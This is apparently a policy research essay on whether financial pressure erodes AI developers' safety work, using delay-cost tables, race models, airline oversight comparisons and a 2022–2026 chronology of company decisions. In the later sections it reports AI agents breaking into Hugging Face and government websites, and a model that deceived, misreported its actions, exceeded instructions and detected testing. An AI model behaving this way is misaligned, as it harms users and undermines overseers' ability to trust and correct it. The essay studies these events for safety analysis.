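| $10 billion | $17 million | $83 million | $250 million |
| $50 billion | $83 million | $417 million | $1,250 million |
| $100 billion | $167 million | $833 million | $2,500 million |

For the company with $50 billion of annual revenue, a month's delay costs more than the 300 researchers, at $1 million each, if the delay reduces that month's revenue by more than 7.2 percent. At $2 million per researcher, the reduction would have to exceed 14.4 percent.

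The table may overstate the cost, because lost sales are not all lost profit. If half the customers buy a month later, and the company saves 50 cents in computing costs on each dollar of sales it never makes, the $417 million falls to about $104 million.

But customers may also leave for good. If 2 percent of them switch to a rival and stay away for a year, the company loses $1 billion. Delay is also expensive for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue grew by roughly 45 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 13 percent a month. If all of this growth came from new models, and a month's delay pushed it back by a month, revenue would be about 12 percent lower than planned in every later month for as long as growth continued at that rate. Growth doesn't depend that much on a single model, but losing a tenth of revenue for one month is a plausible guess.

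Over a year, computing power for safety work could cost a developer more than a delay. If it spent $20 billion a year on computing for research and gave 6 percent to safety, that share would be $1.2 billion, nearly the cost of three one-month delays. But the whole cost of a delay falls at once, often in the quarter when managers are trying to reach a forecast. Companies seem to have accepted more injuries to gain a cent or two per share, so avoiding a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars would be a strong temptation.

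### How well does the comparison with airlines hold?

Airlines fly millions of times a year, and Rose could study nearly 1,000 accidents over three decades. An AI developer releases a few frontier models a year, each different from the last, so nobody has a long accident record to use in judging whether a cut to safety work did any harm. Insurers can't price the risk well either.

An airline also has to stop cutting at some point, because the law limits how long it can put off an overhaul. AI developers have few binding minimum standards like this. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

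The possible harm is also much larger. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that no single insurer could cover the damage from a catastrophe, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could not either. The judgment-proof problem can therefore apply even to a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

In other ways, AI developers have less reason to cut safety work, because safety staff cost little relative to their total spending. Dismissing 300 researchers who each cost $1 million a year would save $300 million a year, less than three days of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. A sensible finance chief would look for larger savings elsewhere. But companies don't always cut sensibly, as BP showed when it saved $150,000 on a pipe, and bad cuts are especially likely when every department gets the same savings target.

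Customers will also pay for some kinds of safety, such as an AI agent that doesn't delete their files. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that business buyers are paying more attention to reliability and security, although the 820 decision-makers in its survey most often judged AI by productivity and cost savings. Some alignment work also improves the product, since a model that follows instructions better is safer and more useful.

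The profit motive therefore gives companies a reason to keep funding work that prevents frequent, visible failures, but much less reason to fund research on whether a model hides its aims or on attacks that have never happened. Similarly, in the older industries, the new owners of nuclear plants worked to prevent shutdowns, while listed coal mines tolerated minor lapses.

### Could a shortage of money make AI safer?

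Training and running models costs far more than safety research, so a shortage of money might mainly slow AI development. Safety researchers would then have longer to prepare for each new level of capability. Airlines don't get this benefit, because flying the same aircraft for another year doesn't give anybody time to make the next one safer.

Gan's model can show how much this depends on what a developer cuts. In the model, progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed, or 22.1 months if the developer moves half of its capability computing to customers. The delay is only about four months because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does, and that research has diminishing returns.

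Safety researchers gain those four months. But if the developer also halves their computing power, they learn 15 percent more slowly, so in 22.1 months they learn only what would have taken 18.9 months before, and almost all of the benefit disappears. If they get no computing power at all, they learn just 11 months' worth.

A severe shortage of money would also stop developers from buying more chips. Gan doesn't consider this case, but the same equations imply that if computing power stopped growing at the start of the period and developers kept dividing it as before, the 18 months would lengthen to about 32. A shortage would therefore help most if it stopped the industry's expansion without reducing the share of computing power that goes to safety.

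Neither condition is certain. Developers have already signed contracts for a lot of computing power, and a company that must pay for chips whether or not it uses them has little reason to leave them idle. The calculation also assumes that safety knowledge accumulates steadily over time. If researchers can learn important things only from more powerful models, delay is worth less.

### One developer short of money, or all of them

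Developers respond to one another, so it matters whether all of them are short of money or only one. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model of competition between developers, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each developer has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The developer with the highest score wins the race, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster.

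Winning safely is worth 1 to a developer, and a disaster is worth nothing. If a rival wins safely, the developer gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it hates losing. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety level s. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can be as careful as it likes until the runner-up would rather cut its safety and win, which happens when s rises above

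s = Δ / e

or never, if this is more than 1.

For example, if the leader is ahead by 0.4 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the leader runs short of money and its lead shrinks to 0.2, its safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent. If the runner-up runs short of money instead and the lead grows to 0.5, the leader can be completely safe.

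In this model, a shortage that reduces both developers' capabilities by the same amount does not change the risk of disaster, but one that halves their capabilities also halves the lead, which makes disaster more likely. The model does not include time, so it leaves out the extra months for safety research, which are the main reason to hope that scarcity helps.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied what happens when computing power becomes more expensive. In their model, developers divide computing power between performance and safety, and more capable systems may be harder to make safe. If the price rises for everyone, identical developers become safer only if greater capability makes safety sufficiently harder to achieve.

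Suppose safety work and performance work both have square-root returns, and developers halve the computing power they use for each. If 1 percent more performance lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by 1.5 percent, those odds rise by 19 percent. If it lowers them by only 0.5 percent, they fall by 16 percent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues also checked the result only by solving the model for many sets of assumptions, which falls short of a proof.

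They also tried giving one developer cheaper computing power than its rivals. A large enough discount brought the chance of disaster as close to zero as they wanted, because the others could no longer compete and the favoured developer could spend freely on safety. A small discount, however, could make disaster more likely. By the same reasoning, a funding shortage may be safer if it leaves one rich developer far ahead than if it leaves several struggling rivals close together.

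A developer that runs short of money when its rivals do not will probably fall behind, and people who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponents' last move. The participants were not running companies, but the result fits the theory that owners gamble when they have little left to lose.

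Financial pressure could also make AI companies less patient, and so less willing to slow down for safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race or slow down while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so each has a reason to slow down if the other does. In the model, firms are more likely to slow down when safety research advances faster and when they care more about future profits. A firm that may not survive the year presumably cares less about future profits, and if it also cuts safety research, it weakens both reasons to slow down. Secrecy also makes slowing down less likely, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

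Gan's results suggest that developers rush more because of rivalry than impatience. In the baseline with three developers, each month of delay would noticeably reduce the industry's total risk of catastrophe. Ordinary impatience and each developer's neglect of the danger to others explain less than a tenth of the pressure to go so fast, so the contest for commercial leadership must explain the rest. If all three followed a common rule, they would take 69 months instead of 18. If only one slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way.

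The same would probably happen if a shortage of money slowed one developer. The industry would gain little time, and the struggling company would have a strong reason to cut its tests. The situation in late 2026 is closer to this than to a general shortage, because OpenAI urgently needs money and its main rivals don't. Those rivals can't be expected to wait. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

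### If AI shares crash

Abundant funding is also dangerous, because most of it goes toward developing AI faster. If a developer spends 6 percent of its research computing budget on safety, each extra $1 billion adds $60 million for safety and $940 million for other research, most of which presumably makes models more powerful. A crash would shrink both budgets, but probably not by the same proportion.

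Transformer's 2025 article *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* argues that a crash would probably delay artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking). But companies with enough money and conviction could buy computing power for a fraction of its cost and speed up their research. Google and Meta seem the most likely buyers because of their advertising profits.

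If there were fewer developers, they might race less hard, as they do in Gan's model. Which ones survived would still matter a great deal, because a careful company that depends on investors could fail while a careless one with a rich parent company stayed in business.

A crash could also affect politics. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an online post from April 2025, argues that campaigners should press for restrictions while the industry is weak. One reader objected that the post didn't explain how. A crash could instead reduce public support for restrictions, because people who had warned about powerful AI might seem to have fallen for the hype. All of this is guesswork, since no crash has yet hit companies with models as capable as today's.

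Safety researchers outside AI companies could lose funding at the same time as those inside, because many depend on donations and some donors' wealth is in AI shares. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) of the Associated Press reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the company's early December value of about $1.4 trillion, 5 percent is worth about $70 billion. If the share price halved, any shares the fund still held would lose half their value. Only part of this money is likely to go to safety research, but even a small part could pay for a lot of research.

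This dependence may also make donors and researchers reluctant to support measures that would lower AI share prices. The money may not reach the company's critics. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

If a crash slowed AI progress, outside researchers would have less money but more time to do their work. But a crash caused by cheap competition or high interest rates might hardly slow the richest developers, in which case researchers would have less money and no extra time. Donors can reduce this risk by selling some of their AI shares while prices are high and setting the cash aside for grants.

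## Have AI developers cut safety work under financial pressure?

Since 2022, technology companies have dismissed safety staff, shortened tests and withdrawn promises about AI. Financial pressure was clearly one reason for the cuts at Twitter, which had heavy debts. At the frontier AI developers, competition and reorganisation usually explain the cuts better than financial pressure does. OpenAI has also withheld a model even while losing billions of dollars a quarter.

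### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received close to that much. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the team's share at only 1 or 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

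OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said the promise could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the second interpretation, the team's small share did not break the promise. But the team lasted only ten months, so OpenAI never reached the year when it would have had to provide most of the rest.

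The team's share of OpenAI's computing power would also have shrunk over time, because the promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by 2023. Suppose that was 100 units a year, and the team got five every year. If OpenAI's capacity doubled annually, the team's share would fall from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, into other research groups. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They planned to shift emphasis from theories about future models to testing models under development.

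More people left that summer. Fortune (2024) named eight, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, estimated that the number of staff working on the long-term risks of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Most of those who left resigned rather than being laid off. Obsolete reported that Schulman joined Anthropic, so some of the expertise moved to a rival.

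OpenAI was losing money in this period, but investors were still willing to fund it. Microsoft had agreed in January 2023 to put in a reported $10 billion. Chips were harder to get than money, and any chip that safety researchers used could not serve ChatGPT's customers or train the next model. Internal politics probably mattered too. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its computing power. Another source said the team had been short of it from the start, which would suggest that OpenAI had always given this research a low priority.

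Disbanding the safety team may have done less harm than giving it too little computing power. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had moved the researchers into its main research division. Safety researchers may have more influence on a model if they work with the people building it, but they may also find it harder to protect their time and computing power when a launch is late.

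### Job cuts at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Twitter is the clearest example of a company that cut safety staff for financial reasons. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, partly with about $13 billion in loans that Twitter itself had to repay. He soon dismissed about half the staff, saying there was no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

Twitter later told Australia's online safety regulator that by May 2023 it had 80 percent fewer engineers working on trust and safety, which covers problems such as abuse and harassment. Its whole trust-and-safety workforce, including contractors, had shrunk by 30 percent. Musk told the BBC that he had cut the company's total staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, also a fall of about 80 percent. So he does not seem to have singled out the safety engineers, but he did not protect them either. Debt was one of his motives,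 but he also wanted Twitter to remove fewer posts.

Microsoft had made more than $70 billion in profit the year before it closed a team that helped product designers apply its ethical principles for AI. The closure, in early 2023, was part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 had left it with seven. In a recording from that month obtained by journalists, an executive told the team that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI. The most likely explanation for the closure is that Microsoft was in a hurry to beat its rivals.

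Meta was similarly rich when it cut staff who reviewed its products for privacy and other risks in October 2025. The company said its review programme had matured and that software could handle routine decisions more consistently. Internal documents from earlier that year showed that Meta hoped to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments, which would also let it launch products faster. Even if the software worked well, Meta would have fewer people to notice risks the software wasn't programmed to look for.

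### Days of testing instead of months

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine its new o3 model, compared with the six months it spent testing GPT-4 two years earlier. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said the testing had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and Musk's xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to eight people. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

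Automation can save a lot of time, and GPT-4's six months of testing may have been unusually long. But automated tests mostly check for dangers someone has already thought of, and the testers complained that they lacked time and resources. Their account is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI cut some safety work. It is weak evidence that a lack of money was the cause, because OpenAI had just announced a funding round of up to $40 billion.

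The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing for catastrophic risks and requiring safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to a new clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It gave competition as the reason it might weaken its rules, and a company could use such a clause whether or not it was short of money.

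### The safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in 2026

OpenAI dissolved two more safety-related teams in 2026. The first was its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported early in the year that the company had moved all seven members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist".

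The second, the Preparedness team, was more important. It examined whether models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In August, OpenAI divided the team's duties among existing departments. Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026) notes that the team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, had started only in February. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) describes concern that this would weaken oversight as OpenAI prepared to go public.

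OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team at a bad time. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On August 7, OpenAI decided that its new Astra models might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It dissolved the team within about ten days of that decision.

But saving money is an unlikely explanation for either decision. Moving seven people to other teams saves almost nothing, and OpenAI said it was reassigning the Preparedness team's work, not ending it. A company about to sell shares might prefer not to have a separate team that could object to a launch, but nobody has produced evidence that this was the motive. OpenAI hasn't published how many people still do the work, so outsiders can't tell whether it was cut.

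Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. In an earlier version, OpenAI had also said it was free from the need to make a financial return. Investors had pressed for the restructuring, so financial pressure probably influenced the new wording. However, a mission statement is poor evidence of how much safety work a company does.

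### Anthropic in February 2026

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too powerful for it to keep safe. In February 2026, it replaced this promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which are goals that the company publishes and grades itself on.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that promises by one company alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He thought the world would be no safer if one careful company stopped while the others carried on. *Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

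Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic made the promise when investors valued the company at about $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion and dropped it at $380 billion. The post argues that companies abandon any commitment that becomes a disadvantage, but accepts that the dates can't show that money caused the change.

A cash shortage is very unlikely to explain the change, because Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month. Investors' expectations could still have mattered. A company worth $380 billion has more to lose by pausing than one worth $4 billion, and it may need to convince future shareholders that it will keep releasing products. But OpenAI had allowed itself to weaken its own policy ten months earlier, also citing rivals. Competition is the simplest explanation, since two companies with quite different finances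 moved in the same direction and gave the same reason.

In the same month, by contrast, Anthropic gave up federal customers rather than let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes. Its agreement with the Defense Department was worth up to $200 million, less than 1 percent of the money it had just raised. Anthropic could have lost more, because companies that work for the government might also have avoided its models.

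The refusal shows that Anthropic was willing to lose sales over how people used its models, though it was in an unusually good position to do so. Its finances alone can't explain both decisions, because it had the same money when it dropped one commitment and kept the other. One difference is that a rival could gain ground on Anthropic's technology during a pause, whereas losing a customer would not slow Anthropic's research.

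Two months later, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because the model could find security holes in every major operating system and browser. It offered the model to about 40 companies instead. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access through a contractor on the first day. Some critics thought Anthropic's warning about the model was meant to raise the company's value before it sold shares. Even if they were right, Anthropic gave up some sales, and it may also have been acting out of caution.

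In June, three days after announcing its plan to go public, Anthropic said in a report that it would pause only if its competitors verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches considers this a promise that Anthropic will never have to keep. Yet in November, Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals. It had just raised tens of billions of dollars from its share sale, so it could easily afford the delay, though it now had to answer to public shareholders.

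### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Landymore notes that Altman had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort". By August, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, about 2 percent of OpenAI's current annualized revenue.

Financial pressure explains OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT better than it explains any other decision by a frontier developer, because advertisements exist to raise money and OpenAI was spending far more than it earned. It is less clear whether the decision made ChatGPT less safe. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned over it, warned that people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising based on those conversations could be used to manipulate them. OpenAI said that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not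 show advertisements to children or beside sensitive topics.

Advertising may still give OpenAI a reason to keep people talking to ChatGPT longer, which could conflict with the interests of users who depend on it too much. OpenAI accepted this new risk to earn more money, but it did not dismiss safety staff or cancel tests to make room for advertisements.

### OpenAI slows its training and withholds a model

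After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did more safety work. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also postponed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28 after introducing new security requirements.

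The company said these measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It moved its computing work to more secure systems and gave safety and alignment projects priority in the move. Automated monitors now had to check models' actions whenever the models used tools in training or tests. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that an activity was harmless, they had to pause it.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because its Astra models were using so much computing capacity. OpenAI was therefore turning away paying customers while adding monitoring that used more computing power, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a need for revenue were driving its decisions.

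OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it canceled the second release on September 28. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the newer model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it also went beyond its instructions without checking with the user. OpenAI decided to work on safer successors rather than fix this model and sell it.

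OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and trying to raise more money, so it had strong reasons to release an impressive new product. This is the best evidence so far that a developer under financial pressure can put safety first. OpenAI has since repeated, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

But several things made the decision easier. Customers dislike an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, which made the model's faults a commercial problem as well as a moral one. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell. The company was also under close scrutiny. The week before, it had disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and it had paused training its most advanced models again. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns,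 as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly again after a slower period. When the company withheld the model, it was losing a great deal of money but could expect to earn much more soon, though it had less reason to expect this by November.

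### The next model and a weak autumn

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. According to the company's announcement, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. In its safety report, OpenAI also described more signs that the model detected when people were testing it, which makes good results harder to trust.

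These results are mixed and don't show whether OpenAI lowered its standards. GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short in two areas, keeping to its instructions and being honest about its work. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at keeping to its instructions, but it still had weaknesses in honesty about its work. To judge whether OpenAI had become more lenient, outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests and the level that OpenAI considered good enough.

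GPT-6.2 disappointed customers. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below what the company had expected. That implies a target of about $62.5 billion, and a shortfall of roughly $1 billion a month.

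Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion for each month that revenue stayed so far below target. That figure assumes the decision caused the whole shortfall, but Forlini reports that early testers also disliked aspects of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that Google and Amazon had released popular models. OpenAI may also have set its target after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, in which case the shortfall would not include the revenue lost by withholding it.

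The dates also don't show that weak revenue made OpenAI release GPT-6.2 Astra too early. The company had planned a new model for October, so a November launch was not obviously rushed. OpenAI may also have needed money less urgently than its trouble with investors suggests. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would cover nearly three years of spending at the 2026 rate if it were all cash, but a balance sheet also includes assets that a company can't spend quickly.

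OpenAI seems more worried about losing ground to rivals. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for every developer. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the company saw its training pauses as a disadvantage because its competitors might not have stopped. Altman had raised the idea of a coordinated pause with his staff in September, before growth stalled. A company that wants relief from competition has an obvious interest in such a proposal, but Kaplan had made much the same argument when Anthropic was growing fast.

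### Figures for staff and computing power

The published figures are too few to show whether any developer's safety spending has risen or fallen. They also measure different things.

| Company and period | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | About 1–2 percent | Computing power for the Superalignment team |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | About 25 people | Superalignment team when it closed |
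| OpenAI, August 2024 | About 16 people, down from 30 | One former employee's estimate of staff working on long-term risks |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 20 percent | Extra computing power for monitoring, relative to the use it monitors |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | About 6 percent | Safety's share of research and development computing power in one week |

The first and fourth rows measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI increased its safety share at least tenfold. The 20 percent applies only to the computing power that OpenAI uses to run the models being monitored. If these models used a tenth of the company's total computing power, monitoring them would take about 2 percent of the total. The monitors also prevent immediate harm, whereas the Superalignment team did research on future systems, so monitoring could grow while that research shrank.

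Staff numbers are similarly hard to interpret. When OpenAI moves a researcher from a safety team to a product team, that person may continue the same work or switch to making ChatGPT faster. Anthropic's transfers of technical staff to safety work in 2026 are a better sign, but the company did not say how many people already worked on safety.

### How outsiders rate the developers

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked a panel of independent experts to grade AI developers' safety practices. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. No company received more than a D for its plans to control AI as capable as humans. OpenAI rose to a C+ in the institute's next ratings that December.

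In July 2025, the French non-profit SaferAI published ratings of the companies' risk management, with similar results. Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. SaferAI considered all the scores weak.

Google and Meta made enormous profits but ranked below Anthropic and OpenAI, which both depended on investors. If a shortage of money were the main cause of poor safety practices, the richer companies should have ranked higher. But the ratings cover only five companies, which also differ in their founders, histories and products. The ratings also give a lot of credit for published policies, which cost little compared with computing power and which a company may not follow. And because they date from 2025, they don't capture any effect of the events of 2026.

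### How strong is the evidence that finance was the cause?

In the table, finance includes debt, losses and pressure from investors, but not competition by itself. The ratings in the last column are judgements.

| Event | Finances at the time | Likeliest explanation | Evidence that finance was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cuts safety staff, 2022–23 | Losses and $13 billion of buyout loans | Cost-cutting, and an owner who wanted less moderation | Strong |
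| Microsoft closes its AI ethics team, 2023 | Very profitable | Hurry to release products | Weak |
| OpenAI denies Superalignment its promised computing power, 2023–24 | Losses, but ample investment | Scarce chips and internal politics | Weak to moderate |
| OpenAI shortens testing, 2025 | Losses, but a funding round of up to $40 billion | Competition | Weak |
| Meta cuts risk reviewers, 2025 | Very profitable | Automation and faster launches | Weak |
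| OpenAI dissolves two safety-related teams, 2026 | Large losses and a planned share sale | Reorganisation | Weak |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | $30 billion newly raised | Competition | Weak |
| OpenAI puts advertisements in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Large losses | Need for revenue | Strong, but it did not cut safety work |
| Anthropic refuses military terms, February 2026 | $30 billion newly raised | Company policy | None, since it gave up sales |
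| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April 2026 | Growing fast and able to raise money | Fear of misuse, perhaps with some thought of publicity | None to weak |
| OpenAI slows training and withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, August–September 2026 | Large losses, but fast-growing revenue | Security incidents, failed tests and public scrutiny | None, since finance favoured a launch |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Flat revenue and an unfinished funding round | Normal release schedule, as far as outsiders can tell | Weak |
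| Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | Newly raised money from its share sale | Safety concerns | None, though it could afford the delay |

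## What could protect safety work when money is short?

Governments protect safety at airlines and nuclear plants with inspections, compulsory insurance and rules that require companies to set money aside. AI developers face weaker versions of some of these protections and none of the others. Anthropic and OpenAI also have unusual boards with the authority to put safety ahead of profit. This helps them resist pressure from shareholders, but not from lenders or the companies that supply computing power.

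### Watching airlines that lose money

A legal minimum can stop a firm from cutting a precaution, whatever pressure it is under, as long as inspectors can check the precaution and breaking the rule costs more than obeying it. Inspectors can't check everything, so they must choose where to look. Rose suggested that the FAA could use her results to decide where extra enforcement would do the most good, since profits seem to affect safety most at small and medium-sized airlines.

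Groff explains that a new American airline needs approval from the FAA for its safety and from the Department of Transportation (DOT) for its finances and management. The airline must show that it can pay its start-up costs and a quarter of its first year's operating costs, and the DOT then watches it closely for five years. AI developers need no such approval. If OpenAI had to hold enough money to cover a quarter's costs, it would need about $21 billion, judging by its revenue and adjusted loss for the third quarter of 2026.

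In March 2006, three months after the Chalk's crash, the FAA told its inspectors to score airlines' financial stability from 1 to 10. They look for warning signs that an airline is postponing discretionary spending such as training, selling assets such as spare parts, or losing valuable suppliers. An airline with one of these signs scores 6 or 7, and an airline with all three scores 1 or 2. Inspectors add this score to others for safety and the workforce, and must reassess the airline's risks if the total is low. The signs may give earlier warning than a credit rating, which usually falls after the trouble has started. But the FAA had already abandoned a list of "distressed carriers" because it couldn't defend its ratings.

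Auditors have repeatedly found that the FAA does this badly. *Safety Oversight of an Air Carrier Industry in Transition* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2005) examined five large airlines with record losses and found that inspectors had increased their checks only at the three in or near bankruptcy. In 2003 inspectors skipped 26 percent of the 3,541 inspections they had planned at these airlines, and more than half of the skipped inspections were in areas where they had already identified risks. Some inspectors were reluctant to record new risks because doing so would have given them more inspections than they could finish.

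The scores were partly a response to that audit, but they did not solve the problem. A later audit of regional airlines, *FAA Oversight Is Not Keeping Pace With the Changes*, found that inspectors hesitated to use the financial tool because they didn't know enough to judge an airline's finances. CFO (2018) reports that inspectors at Republic Airways knew its share price had collapsed and that it was short of pilots, but did not think this made the airline riskier. They changed little about their oversight after it went bankrupt.

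Regulators can run short of money too. Newsday reports that when the FAA lacked staff or travel funds, managers told inspectors to check United Airlines' maintenance remotely, although agency policy was to postpone inspections they could not do on site.

Closer inspection may still be useful. The large airlines lost $37.2 billion in about four years, but when the 2005 audit came out, they had gone more than three years without a fatal crash. The auditors thought newer aircraft and the airlines' own safety data might have helped. Nobody has measured how much the extra inspections contributed, so the case for them rests mainly on Rose's results and common sense.

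The 2005 audit also found a problem at growing airlines, which may be more relevant to AI. One low-cost airline increased its flights by 59 percent in three years while cutting its mechanics by 14 percent. That left about 85 percent more flights per mechanic, but the FAA did not identify this as a risk. A regulator that watched only for losses could similarly miss a profitable AI developer whose safety staff couldn't keep up with its models.

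### What the law requires of AI developers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding minimum. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, more than the $1.25 billion it would lose if delaying a model reduced its sales by a tenth for three months. A fine that large could change a finance chief's calculation if the company expects the Commission to impose it.

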